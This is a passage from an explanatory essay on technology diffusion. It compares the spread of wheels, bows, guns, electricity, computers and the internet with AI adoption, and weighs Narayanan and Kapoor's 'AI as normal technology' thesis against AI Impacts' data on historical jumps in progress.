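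The usual explanation for why Mexico had no carts is that it had no oxen or horses to pull them. That may be most of the reason, but not all of it if European miners pushed the first carts by hand. Steep ground and soft paths probably mattered too, since a porter can walk where a cart gets stuck.

Elsewhere, people who had seen carts decided they could manage without them. Bulliet gives pre-modern Japan as an example in Columbia News' *Professor’s Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*. European farmers had used carts for a very long time, but noblemen preferred to ride horses until some time between 1450 and 1560, when the upper classes suddenly became enthusiastic about owning carriages. In *the wheel a great innovation*, Bulliet argues that wheeled transport isn't an obviously good idea. Before there were decent roads, rain could turn a route into mud, and the wheel needed many other inventions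 to be really useful.

The Middle East went further and gave up carts it already had. *Why They Lost The Wheel* (Bulliet, 1973) describes how carts, wagons and chariots disappeared from most of the region over roughly the first four or five centuries AD, while the potter's wheel and the waterwheel remained in use. In the 1780s the French traveler Volney still found it remarkable that there was not a single cart in all of Syria. Bulliet thinks people stopped maintaining roads for wheeled traffic because they had stopped using carts, whereas some historians blamed bad roads for the carts' disappearance.

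They had switched to camels. A camel could carry between 300 and 500 pounds, ate desert plants that had no other use, and needed only a saddle. The region had few trees, and a saddle took much less wood than a wagon. Judging by the Roman emperor Diocletian's edict on prices, camel transport was about 20% cheaper than wagon transport. Over several centuries, that modest advantage was enough to wipe out the wagon-making industry.

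People in southern Arabia probably domesticated the camel in the fourth millennium BC, so this cheaper form of transport was available, in principle, long before it replaced wheeled vehicles. Bulliet explains the delay mainly by politics. The empires of the settled lands kept camel-breeding nomads out with fortified frontiers, and their own merchants controlled the caravan trade. The nomads then developed a better saddle and began to fight with long lances, which suited riders who sat high above horsemen. Their military power let them take over the desert trade routes and gradually move into farming districts, where anyone with goods to carry could rent a camel from them.

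No Tech Magazine quotes Basalla as saying that after comparing the camel with the ox, one wonders why the Near East ever adopted the wheel. Basalla adds that Western scholars overestimated wheeled vehicles in the ancient Near East and underestimated pack animals, which had always carried a large share of the goods. The idea that the wheel is a universal human need, like fire, is fairly recent.

Camels replaced the wheel slowly, as the gradual view would predict, and the wheel's return was also slow, beginning with Turkish migrants in the eleventh century and ending with the automobile. But these cases don't show that a tool steadily extends human powers once people have it. In Mexico the wheel had no known effect on transport, and in Syria people were better off without it. Its influence depended on animals, roads, politics and the price of the alternatives, so the wheel had no typical rate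 of spread that could be used to predict how fast something else will spread.

### From the spear-thrower to the bow

The origin of the bow is even more obscure than that of the wheel. Archaeologists have argued for bows in South Africa 64,000 years ago, in France 54,000 years ago and in South Asia 48,000 years ago. These claims rest mostly on small points of stone or bone that look like arrowheads, because the wood and string of a bow rot quickly. *Assessment of complex projectiles in the early Late Pleistocene at Aduma, Ethiopia* describes the case for an African origin of bows or spear-throwers, 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, as circumstantial.

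A spear-thrower, or atlatl, is a rod that extends the thrower's arm. A hook at one end holds the tail of a light spear, called a dart. In some regions, hunters probably went straight from the javelin to the bow, as *Atlatl use equalizes female and male projectile weapon velocity* notes, although archaeologists often assume that the atlatl came in between because it is easier to make than a bow.

The bow is a harder case for the premise about small steps. An arrow is a smaller version of a dart, so it has an obvious predecessor. But a bow stores energy in bent wood and then releases it, while an atlatl is a lever, and no series of small improvements turns a lever into a spring. Basalla's supporters could reasonably reply that hunters may already have known about springy branches from setting traps, but nobody can check this because the traps would also have rotted.

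North America has a much better record of the change from the atlatl to the bow, because the change happened late there and because ice and dry caves preserved some of the wood. *Rapid adoption of bow technology across western North America ∼1,400 years ago* (Buchanan, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) uses 140 radiocarbon dates for 136 weapons. It leaves out stone points, which are hard to classify, and includes only objects clearly identifiable as atlatls, darts, bows or arrows. It splits the sample at 55 degrees north, a line that crosses northern British Columbia. Most of the northern weapons had melted out of ice patches, and most of the southern ones came from caves and rock shelters between northern Mexico and the northwestern United States.

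The bow seems to have arrived in both regions around AD 550. Northern hunters then used it alongside the atlatl for about a thousand years, but in the south the atlatl disappears from the sample almost as soon as the bow appears. Buchanan and colleagues call the southern change a disruptive replacement, in which the advantages of the new weapon were immediately obvious. They suggest that northern hunters kept the atlatl as insurance, because a failed hunt could be fatal in a place with long winters and unpredictable game, and a second weapon might work better in the cold or against certain animals.

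The same invention therefore spread abruptly in the south and slowly in the north, as far as these dates can show. The northern result looks fairly secure, and it corrects an earlier study of ice-patch weapons that had put the overlap at only about 174 years. The southern result is less certain because it depends on 17 bows and arrows from a very large area, fewer than two for each century after the bow arrived. At that rate, a century in which hunters used both weapons equally would leave about one dart in the sample, and could easily leave none. The bow's estimated arrival date in the south is also imprecise, ranging from about AD 130 to AD 930.

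In *Sedentism, Social Change, Warfare, and the Bow in the Ancient Pueblo Southwest*, Reed and Geib (2013) report a slower start in part of the same region. They agree that the bow was in general use there by about AD 500, but they also describe sites in Utah and near the Arizona border from the AD 200s and 300s, and possibly one from AD 100, with points so small that they must be arrowheads. Some neighboring sites from the same period contain only dart points. If Reed and Geib are right, some groups had the bow for two or three centuries before it was in general use.

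The disagreement comes partly from the choice of evidence. Stone points are plentiful but can be misleading, because hunters resharpened damaged dart points until some were as small as arrowheads. Reed and Geib reject a claim of bows in southern Arizona by 800 BC for this reason. Wooden weapons are easy to identify but rare. In *The Bow and Arrow in Northern North America*, Maschner and Mason (2013) count at least four separate waves of bow use further north, the first 12,000 years ago. Buchanan and colleagues reply that any such early bows were probably independent of the later ones. If the early waves were real, people in the north took up the bow and lost it again, which would make its history less steady than the gradual view assumes.

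### Did the bow reshape societies?

The bow was a large improvement for an individual hunter or fighter. Bettinger (2013), in *Effects of the Bow on Social Organization in Western North America*, estimates that it more than doubled, and probably tripled, a person's success at killing an animal or a human target. The bow also shot faster than an atlatl and could be used in positions where nobody could throw a dart, such as lying down. But it needed more upkeep, couldn't deliver large tips and left no hand free for a shield. Some researchers think its benefits changed the size of human societies as well as hunting.

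Bingham, Souza and Blitz (2013), in *Social Complexity and the Bow in the Prehistoric North American Record*, ask why large societies appeared in prehistoric North America. For about 10,000 years, most North Americans lived in small groups, but by AD 900 to 1100, much larger societies existed in several places that had little contact with one another. Mississippian farmers built towns that may have held as many as 10,000 people, and the Pueblo people of the Southwest built the great houses of Chaco Canyon. The Chumash in California and the Calusa in Florida formed large permanent settlements without farming.

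The three researchers look for a cause that all of these societies shared, and rule out climate, maize and population growth. The climate had changed in similar ways in Eurasia, but large settled societies appeared there thousands of years earlier. Maize had been available in parts of the Southwest for more than a thousand years before farming there intensified, and the Chumash and Calusa didn't depend on it. Population growth looks more like a result of the change than a cause. The remaining explanation is an advanced form of the bow, which arrived a few centuries before the large societies appeared.

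Their preferred explanation is that the bow made it safer to enforce rules, which allowed larger groups to hold together. Large groups have trouble with people who take more than their share or refuse to cooperate, and confronting an armed person is dangerous. But when many people can attack one target from a distance, the danger to each attacker falls very quickly as their number grows. Compared with a fight of 10 against 10, if 100 people face 10, the return fire is spread over ten times as many people and the smaller side lasts only about a tenth as long, so each attacker runs about a hundredth of the risk. This square law also applies to the atlatl, but the bow has about three times the range, so more people can get within range of the same target.

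This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete its list of candidates is. Bingham and colleagues also specify an advanced bow, which lets them set aside evidence of earlier, simpler ones. Their theory predicts growth only where the local food supply allows it. This condition is sensible, but it means that the lack of large towns in the Yukon, where the bow arrived at about the same time as in the south, doesn't count against the theory.

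But they offer a test that could prove them wrong. If the bow worked through enforcement, societies should have grown before serious warfare began. A rival theory holds that the bow made war more intense and groups had to grow to survive it, so the warfare should have come first.

The Pueblo evidence goes against the warfare theory. Reed and Geib point out that people in the region were massacring and scalping each other before they had bows. Conflict seems to have declined in the first few centuries after the bow arrived. The clearest signs of renewed warfare appear only later, including a site in Colorado where attackers killed at least 35 people at once. That order is roughly what the enforcement theory predicts.

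But it doesn't show that the bow was responsible. Pueblo society began to change rapidly about 150 years after the bow came into general use. In the meantime, people had also started making pottery, growing beans and keeping turkeys, and had better varieties of maize. Reed and Geib conclude that several factors combined. According to Archaeology Magazine's *How Bow & Arrow Technology Changed the World* (2013), the evidence from eastern North America that Blitz and Porth (2013) reviewed in *Social Complexity and the Bow in the Eastern Woodlands* supports the enforcement theory. However, Blitz is one of the theory's proponents.

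If the bow did help create the Mississippian and Pueblo towns, its social effects took one or more centuries to develop. That timing would fit the gradual view, but the result would not fit the idea that a new tool only lets people do what they were already doing a little better. A family that took up the bow to hunt deer would have had no reason to expect its descendants to live in a town of thousands.

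### Why slower guns replaced bows

European armies replaced bows with guns even though early guns had a lower rate of fire, which shows that a new weapon can replace an older one despite being worse by an obvious measure. A practiced archer could shoot several arrows in the time a sixteenth-century soldier needed to load and fire a matchlock gun once. In 1595, the English government nonetheless stopped accepting archers in its trained militia.

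Historians usually explain this by armor and training. At close range, a heavy musket ball could go through armor that stopped most arrows. A recruit could learn to use a gun in weeks, whereas a powerful war bow took years of practice and great strength, which an archer could lose through hunger or illness on a long campaign. Commanders could therefore replace dead gunners much more easily than dead archers. Historians still argue about how much each reason mattered, but neither would show up in the rate of shooting.

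Europeans had more than two centuries to get used to handheld guns, which improved slowly from the fourteenth century on. Japan adopted them much faster. Portuguese traders brought matchlocks there in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon learned to copy them. By the battle of Nagashino in 1575, massed gunners were an important part of a Japanese army. Because the slow development had happened elsewhere, a warlord who had grown up with bows and spears could live to face thousands of guns.

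### Which premises hold up

This history supports fairly well the premise that tools can develop in small steps. Alacoque and colleagues have shown how rollers could have gradually become wheels, and guns clearly did improve bit by bit. The bow is the main difficulty, since no known series of devices connects it to the atlatl. But even a complete set of intermediate steps would not guarantee gradual effects, for two reasons.

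One reason is that people choose between whole tools. When an improvement makes a new tool slightly better than the old one, nearly everyone can switch, even though nobody did after the previous ten improvements. How quickly they switch depends on their circumstances, which is why the bow could replace the atlatl quickly in the south and coexist with it for a millennium in the north. The other reason is that the gradual improvements may happen far away, as they did for the guns and later the steamships that reached Japan. Much the same may have happened to southern hunters who first saw a bow in a neighbor's hands.

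The long history of neural networks, which David Moschella emphasizes, is therefore equally compatible with AI affecting people slowly or suddenly.

The premise about slow spread is false as a general rule. Carts vanished from the Middle East over several centuries, but the gun transformed Japanese warfare within a few decades. For the earliest wheels and bows, the evidence is often too thin to show how fast they spread. Suppose the hunters in one valley all changed weapons within twenty years, and those in the next valley did the same a century later. With only a few finds from each valley, and dates that could be off by several decades, an archaeologist would see one gradual transition lasting more than a hundred years. Sparse evidence can also make a slow change look instant, because a century of mixed use may leave no trace.

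This makes the oldest inventions poor evidence about the pace of change, both for people who expect AI to be disruptive and for people who don't. Evidence for the gradual view is more likely to come from technologies whose spread was recorded year by year.

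## Electricity and the internet as evidence for slow spread

Electricity and the internet left much better records than the wheel or the bow. Economists can count the motors in factories and the households online, and compare those counts with output figures. The most careful version of the gradual view relies on such records. It is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI could change the world as much as electricity did and still take decades to do it.

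In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument is about what happens after AI gains an ability, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change whether people agree with it. Their argument therefore does not depend on doubts about AI's abilities, unlike that of David Moschella, who doubts that AI will match electricity at all.

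### From an invention to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often group together as progress. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is developing products that use those methods. Adoption is one person or firm deciding to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society. Their first premise is that these four happen at different speeds. A laboratory might take a few months to invent a method that hospitals need ten years to learn to use.

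Their second premise is that AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use, so society feels them only as fast as AI spreads. On this view, AI methods could well improve suddenly without causing a sudden change in the economy.

The third premise is that diffusion has speed limits that better AI does not remove. Some of these limits come from safety concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the methods behind modern chatbots. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testers don't notice. The medical software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of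 cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

People also have to learn which tasks AI does well, and firms have to rearrange work around it, which limits how fast it spreads. Developers also need to see a product in use before they can improve it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved with practice, but their developers could only let them drive as much as was safe, and the process took more than two decades. Much of what a company knows is not written down, so developers may have to repeat this learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

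Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from these premises that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its methods improve arbitrarily fast. The premises give good reasons to expect a delay but don't establish its length, since speed limits are consistent with a delay of either three years or thirty. The estimate of several decades comes from earlier technologies, mainly electricity, computers and the internet, so it matters a lot why those took as long as they did.

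### Why electric factories took forty years

Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, and the first central power stations in New York and London opened a few years later. Yet around 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. These figures come from the economic historian Paul David (1990), who wanted to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 was as far in time from Edison's inventions as people in 1990 were from the first memory chips and microprocessors.

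The layout of steam-powered factories explains this. One large engine turned a set of long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network, builders built factories with many floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where a shaft could reach them, which was not necessarily the best place for the work. Running even one machine meant keeping the engine and much of the system turning.

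When factory owners first adopted electricity, most replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work organized as before. The owners' buildings and machinery still worked, and the newsletter post *the dynamo the computer and chatgpt* quotes David's argument that replacing them would have been unprofitable. Growing industries were building new plants anyway, so they had less reason to wait.

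The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor, called unit drive, which spread in the 1920s. Engineers could now arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. They could also design long, light, single-story buildings, because the structure no longer had to support heavy shafts. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which covers 1880 to 1930, finds that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same labor and equipment. Managers also had to learn to run such a factory. Workers had more freedom in how they did their jobs, so firms needed different ways of hiring and training them.

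Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after the first power station, and the quality of the motors was not the main obstacle. On this point, David's account supports Narayanan and Kapoor well. But *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War, and even calls it a discontinuity. In this report's terms, it was a change in rate, not a jump. Still, a manager who assumed after two decades of little effect that electricity would go on doing little would have been badly wrong about the 1920s.

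### Steam, computers and the length of the delay

Steam was also slow to raise productivity, but for a different reason. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented an improved steam engine. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, gives Crafts's explanation, which is that the industries that used steam early on were a small part of the British economy. The reasoning is simple arithmetic:

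gain for the whole economy ≈ share of the economy affected × gain within that share

If industries that produce 3% of a country's output become 10% more productive, the country's productivity rises by only about 0.3%. Steam could therefore work extremely well in a cotton mill and still barely change the national figures. Steam's early users may have used it well but been too few to affect those figures much, unlike David's factory owners, who had electricity but used it badly.

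Computers went through a similar period. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", which economists now call Solow's paradox. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, when firms had had time to reorganize around computers and the internet, but slowed again after about ten years.

Kishtainy writes that the gains from computing were historically unprecedented in speed and size compared with those from early steam, and that AI may be faster still. The delays seem to be shrinking. Steam took about sixty years, electricity about forty, and computing about twenty-five, counting from the first microprocessors around 1970. If this pattern continues, AI's delay could be well under twenty-five years. But three cases are very few, and the pattern depends on the starting dates. Counting from the first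 electronic computers in the 1940s, computing took about fifty years, and there is no steady decline. History gives some support for "decades", but not enough to rule out fifteen years or to predict how far AI will depart from the average.

In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman warns against drawing lessons from electrification alone. He calls it a good example because it helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers, but he gives equal weight to two other episodes. The great productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies, and the boom linked to computers ended disappointingly early.

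These episodes suggest quite different futures for AI. AI's payoff will be late if it follows either electricity or computers, but electricity's was large and long-lasting, while that of computers was modest and over within a decade or so. The postwar boom suggests that a glamorous invention may matter less than the steady spread of familiar ones. Great and disappointing technologies both look unimpressive in the early statistics, so a writer who uses only the electricity story can explain away any lack of results by telling people to wait.

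### The internet from research network to mass use

The internet began as a research network called the ARPANET. In 1969 the US Defense Department's research agency used it to link computers at four American institutions. Over the next two decades more universities and laboratories joined, and researchers came to rely on email. In 1983 the network switched to a common set of rules for exchanging data, which let separate networks join into one. During this period very few people outside research, government and the computer industry had any contact with it.

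Mass use of the internet followed the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee designed at CERN, the European physics laboratory. *GenAI is Normal Edtech* (2025), an education blog post that uses the internet as a model for AI, gives the main dates. CERN released the web's source code in 1993, and Mosaic, a browser that could show pictures alongside text, came out soon afterwards. Yahoo followed in 1994, AltaVista in 1995 and Google in 1998. About 14% of American adults were online in the mid-1990s, about half were by 2000, and nearly all are today.

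Whether the internet spread quickly or slowly depends on the starting point. It took more than thirty years to reach half of American adults counting from the first ARPANET link, but only about seven counting from the release of the web's code. AI's starting point could likewise be the release of ChatGPT in 2022 or the mathematics of neural networks in the 1940s. A fair comparison has to use the same kind of starting point for both technologies, and the usual choice is the first product that ordinary people could use.

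As with electricity, getting access to the internet was only the first step. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people who got online in the 1990s first had to buy an expensive computer, and that the connection was slow and there were few websites to visit. Many had already practiced at work or at a friend's house, so they learned gradually while the network improved. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that most office and professional work now goes through the internet, which would have sounded crazy at the start. Some professions collapsed, but in the great majority of jobs the internet helped people rather than replacing them. He adds that the change took a few decades and had only a small effect on productivity.

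In 1998 Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would soon slow, and that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Growth did not slow, and he has admitted the mistake. But in a newspaper column 25 years later, he defended part of the forecast. Over 25-year periods, American statistics show no great boom after the rise of the internet in either output per hour of work or total factor productivity, which measures output against all inputs, including machines and buildings.

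Krugman accepts that these statistics miss free benefits such as watching concerts on YouTube, but says they also missed many benefits of earlier technologies, such as the fall in infant deaths that came with better sanitation. He also compares the internet with the washing machine. About one American household in five had a washing machine in 1920, and by 1970 nearly everyone had one or could use one. Krugman does not find it obvious that broadband made a bigger difference to people's lives.

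The forecast was badly wrong about how many people would use the internet but much closer on productivity. This is a reason to be careful with both kinds of evidence on AI, because a technology can gain users rapidly and change daily life while productivity figures stay weak.

### How quickly people have taken up AI

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later it had 100 million weekly users, and by October 2025 it had more than 800 million. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products, or about one person in seven. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. A speech that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February also suggests that adoption may be much faster than for earlier technologies.

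Narayanan and Kapoor think such claims confuse deployment with diffusion. They criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much sooner than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. They point out that social networks are of little use until a person's friends have joined, that Netflix required a subscription, and that Spotify at first required an invitation. Many early ChatGPT users were also just curious. A year later the number of users had apparently only doubled, so the fastest growth seemed to be over.

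Later figures count against that last point. By October 2025, the number of weekly users had roughly quadrupled from the 200 million they mention, and it kept growing after that. Their broader objection still holds, since a count of users is a poor measure of how much people use a tool or what they use it for.

The most direct comparison with earlier technologies comes from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites as a benchmark. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The personal computer had reached only 20% three years after its first mass-market model. In the follow-up survey a year later, about 55% were using generative AI, compared with about 30% for the internet three years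 after it opened to commercial traffic.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the 2024 figures but question what they mean. An early personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars, so most people who bought one presumably meant to use it. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, and a person who does so occasionally counts as a user. In the 2024 survey, generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by hours of use. This remains a guess, because they give no figures for hours spent on early personal computers.

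One of their examples may weaken the case for slow spread. In the autumn of 2024 OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering and do better on hard questions. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. OpenAI then changed the product so that it chose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Few people had used them before because they had to know the models existed and select them from a menu. This is a good example of the gap between an ability and its use, but a single product update closed much of that gap, without decades of adjustment.

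Companies have moved more slowly than individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one part of the business, based on a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026. The firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, because larger firms were more likely to use it. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50% and 60% used it. But 57% of the firms that used AI used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing.

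Surveys of workers give similar results. In a Gallup poll from the last quarter of 2025, 38% of employees said their workplace had integrated AI, about the same as in the previous quarter, according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* reports a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI every day and 6% used agents.

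Even people who would profit from faster adoption have complained that it is slow. The Indian Express quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as calling the spread of AI through the economy "sort of surprisingly slow". In Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that AI's economic impact could grow a great deal even if its abilities stopped improving immediately.

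This is not slow compared with electricity, however. Motors supplied about 5% of factory power some twenty years after Edison's first power station, while 18% of American firms were using AI about three years after ChatGPT. The two figures measure different things, because a firm counts as using AI even if only one department uses it to write advertisements. Even so, it is hard to argue that the first adoption of AI is following electricity's timetable. If AI does follow that timetable, it will be in the later stage, when firms rebuild their work around the technology.

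### The effect on output so far

AI's economic effects are still small. Kishtainy describes its contribution to productivity as modest and notes that people already speak of a new productivity paradox. In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the case made by the writer Derek Thompson, who pointed out that American economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

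Other evidence supports this. In a National Bureau of Economic Research survey described by The Indian Express, 80% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that the effects in labor market data are modest compared with those in experiments, where people do the same task with and without AI. The likely reason, according to the review, is that firms must reorganize and make other investments before they get the full benefit.

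The formula that explained steam's late arrival also explains much of this gap. Narayanan and Kapoor quote an estimate that generative AI was raising American labor productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875% in 2024. That is the share of working hours that involved AI, between 0.5% and 3.5%, multiplied by a gain of 25% during those hours. A 25% gain is substantial for the person who gets it, but it barely raises the national average while so little work involves AI. If the same gain applied to 40% of working hours, productivity would be 10% higher.

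Software development is a better test, because programmers adopted AI early and face few regulations that would stop them from using it. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2026) describes a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. With AI agents, the developers produced eight times as many lines of code but released only 30% more finished versions for people to use. Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by dividing software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They argue that AI has greatly sped up the writing, but people still have to do most of the rest.

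These numbers are fairly consistent. If writing code used to take about a quarter of a developer's time and is now eight times as fast, the total time for a project falls by a little over a fifth, so developers can finish about 30% more projects. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, a range that includes a quarter. If this explanation is right, writing code even faster would add little, and further gains would have to come from other parts of the job. Lines of code are a poor measure of speed, though, since an agent may write ten lines where a person would write three.

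The software study supports the claim that one slow step can hold back a whole process, but it gives less support to the estimate of "decades". Thirty percent more releases is a large gain for a tool developers had used only briefly, and factory owners waited much longer for a comparable gain from electricity. The data also predate June 2026, and agents have become considerably more capable since then. As a further sign that the effects have begun, Narayanan and Kapoor report that Federal Reserve economists found employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

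The record so far is evidence against the prediction that AI would transform the economy within two or three years of ChatGPT's release, but it doesn't settle what comes next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting debate, notes that proponents of rapid diffusion can also point to the history of electricity, since precedent suggests a long lag even for a technology that later proves transformative.

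### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Critics of the comparison with electricity argue that the causes of the earlier delays do not apply to AI. Electrification required power stations and wiring, and the early internet required home computers and phone lines. People can use AI on devices they already own, at prices that keep falling.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They initially dismissed the common feeling that AI is arriving like a tsunami as a bias, but now think there is a real reason for it. New technologies used to reach people slowly, so people could wait years before deciding whether to use them. Today, anyone who hears about a new use of AI can try it at once, so they have to decide about each one. But Narayanan and Kapoor think this faster access has probably sped up diffusion only slightly, because habits and organizations still change slowly.

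"Slightly" may be an underestimate. In David's account, a main cause of the delay was that old factories still worked and were too valuable to scrap. Most offices face a much smaller version of this problem. A law firm that changes how it reviews contracts may have to replace some software and retrain its staff, but it can keep its building. The comparison is stronger for the other cause of delay, which was that managers needed years of experiment to learn what a good electric factory looked like.

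A more ambitious version of the objection is that AI could do this work too. According to the forecasting review, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that advanced systems might adapt to each organization, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own deployment. The review also cites a model by Tom Davidson in which automating part of the world's mental work speeds up the automation of the rest. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't plan a better factory, an AI agent could in principle study how a company handles its orders, propose a better system, write the software and train the staff to use it.

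Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design will not remove them. No amount of intelligence lets a company skip a legally required drug trial, or makes a software agent liable when a bridge collapses. They add that societies can use laws and professional norms to keep people responsible for important decisions, even where AI could technically take over. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* the view that human and organizational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will, and announced a research organization to study these bottlenecks. They also want evidence on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved it.

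Their reply is convincing for medicine, aviation and other fields where the law demands tests or a responsible person. It is weaker where people don't yet know how to reorganize, since finding out is largely mental work. The point about what societies can choose is partly a recommendation, as they acknowledge when they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". A company under pressure from cheaper competitors may hand over decisions to AI that its managers would rather keep.

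AI could change the economy even if existing firms don't change. New firms can organize around AI from the start, much as growing industries built plants around electricity, and take customers from older firms. Hiring people, winning trust and raising money would probably take them years, though not necessarily decades. This objection to slow spread would be much stronger if the amount of finished software began to grow as fast as the amount of code, because that would mean AI was also removing the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last.

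Slow adoption by businesses also offers little protection against deliberate harm. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology. In November 1988, five years before the public got the web, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the internet. By a common estimate, it disabled about a tenth of the 60,000 computers then online. Few people noticed, because so little depended on the network. A comparable attack today could reach banks, hospitals and power companies, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on stronger defenses against this kind of risk rather than on slow diffusion.

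## How often past technologies made sudden jumps

The histories of electricity and the internet are evidence of how slowly people adopt a new ability, but not of how suddenly the ability can appear. Slow adoption offers little protection if the new ability is dangerous as soon as a few people can use it. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts tried to find out how common jumps are, in the same study that measured their size in years of progress at the old rate.

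AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. It found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred. Many of these appeared in records too patchy for one surprising data point to mean much. One of the largest, at 1,465 years, was Columbus's second voyage, which was much faster than his first. AI Impacts doubts that technology contributed, since the crew had experience by then and intended to reach the place where they landed.

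After the researchers set such cases aside, 14 jumps remained that were both large and robust. They occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). Only ten events caused them, because one event can set records on several measures.

| Date | Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | ship size | about 400 |
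| 1858 | first transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | greatest altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | first non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | nuclear weapons | explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
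| 1957 | first intercontinental missile | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | a new ceramic superconductor | highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

### Why 32% is an upper bound

The researchers were looking for jumps, so their sample contains more of them than a random sample would. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, talking to people, and searching for images of graphs with abrupt rises. They also paid for ideas, offering $50 to $500 for a strong historical example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They then focused on the suggestions they could find data for, and left about fifty unexamined or unfinished.

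The sample favours trends that already seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats 32% as a loose upper bound on the share of similar trends that contain a large, robust jump. However, the researchers studied many trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period, which could make the figure too low.

The ten events are also less varied than they look. Four come from measures of speed across the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern* laid the second telegraph cable. The list would have been noticeably shorter if the researchers had chosen fewer measures involving the Atlantic.

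The data also contain mistakes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) has carried a notice since 2023 that it contains uncorrected errors, which probably don't affect its conclusion that progress was smooth. Grace expected further checking to change many details, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

### What caused the largest jumps

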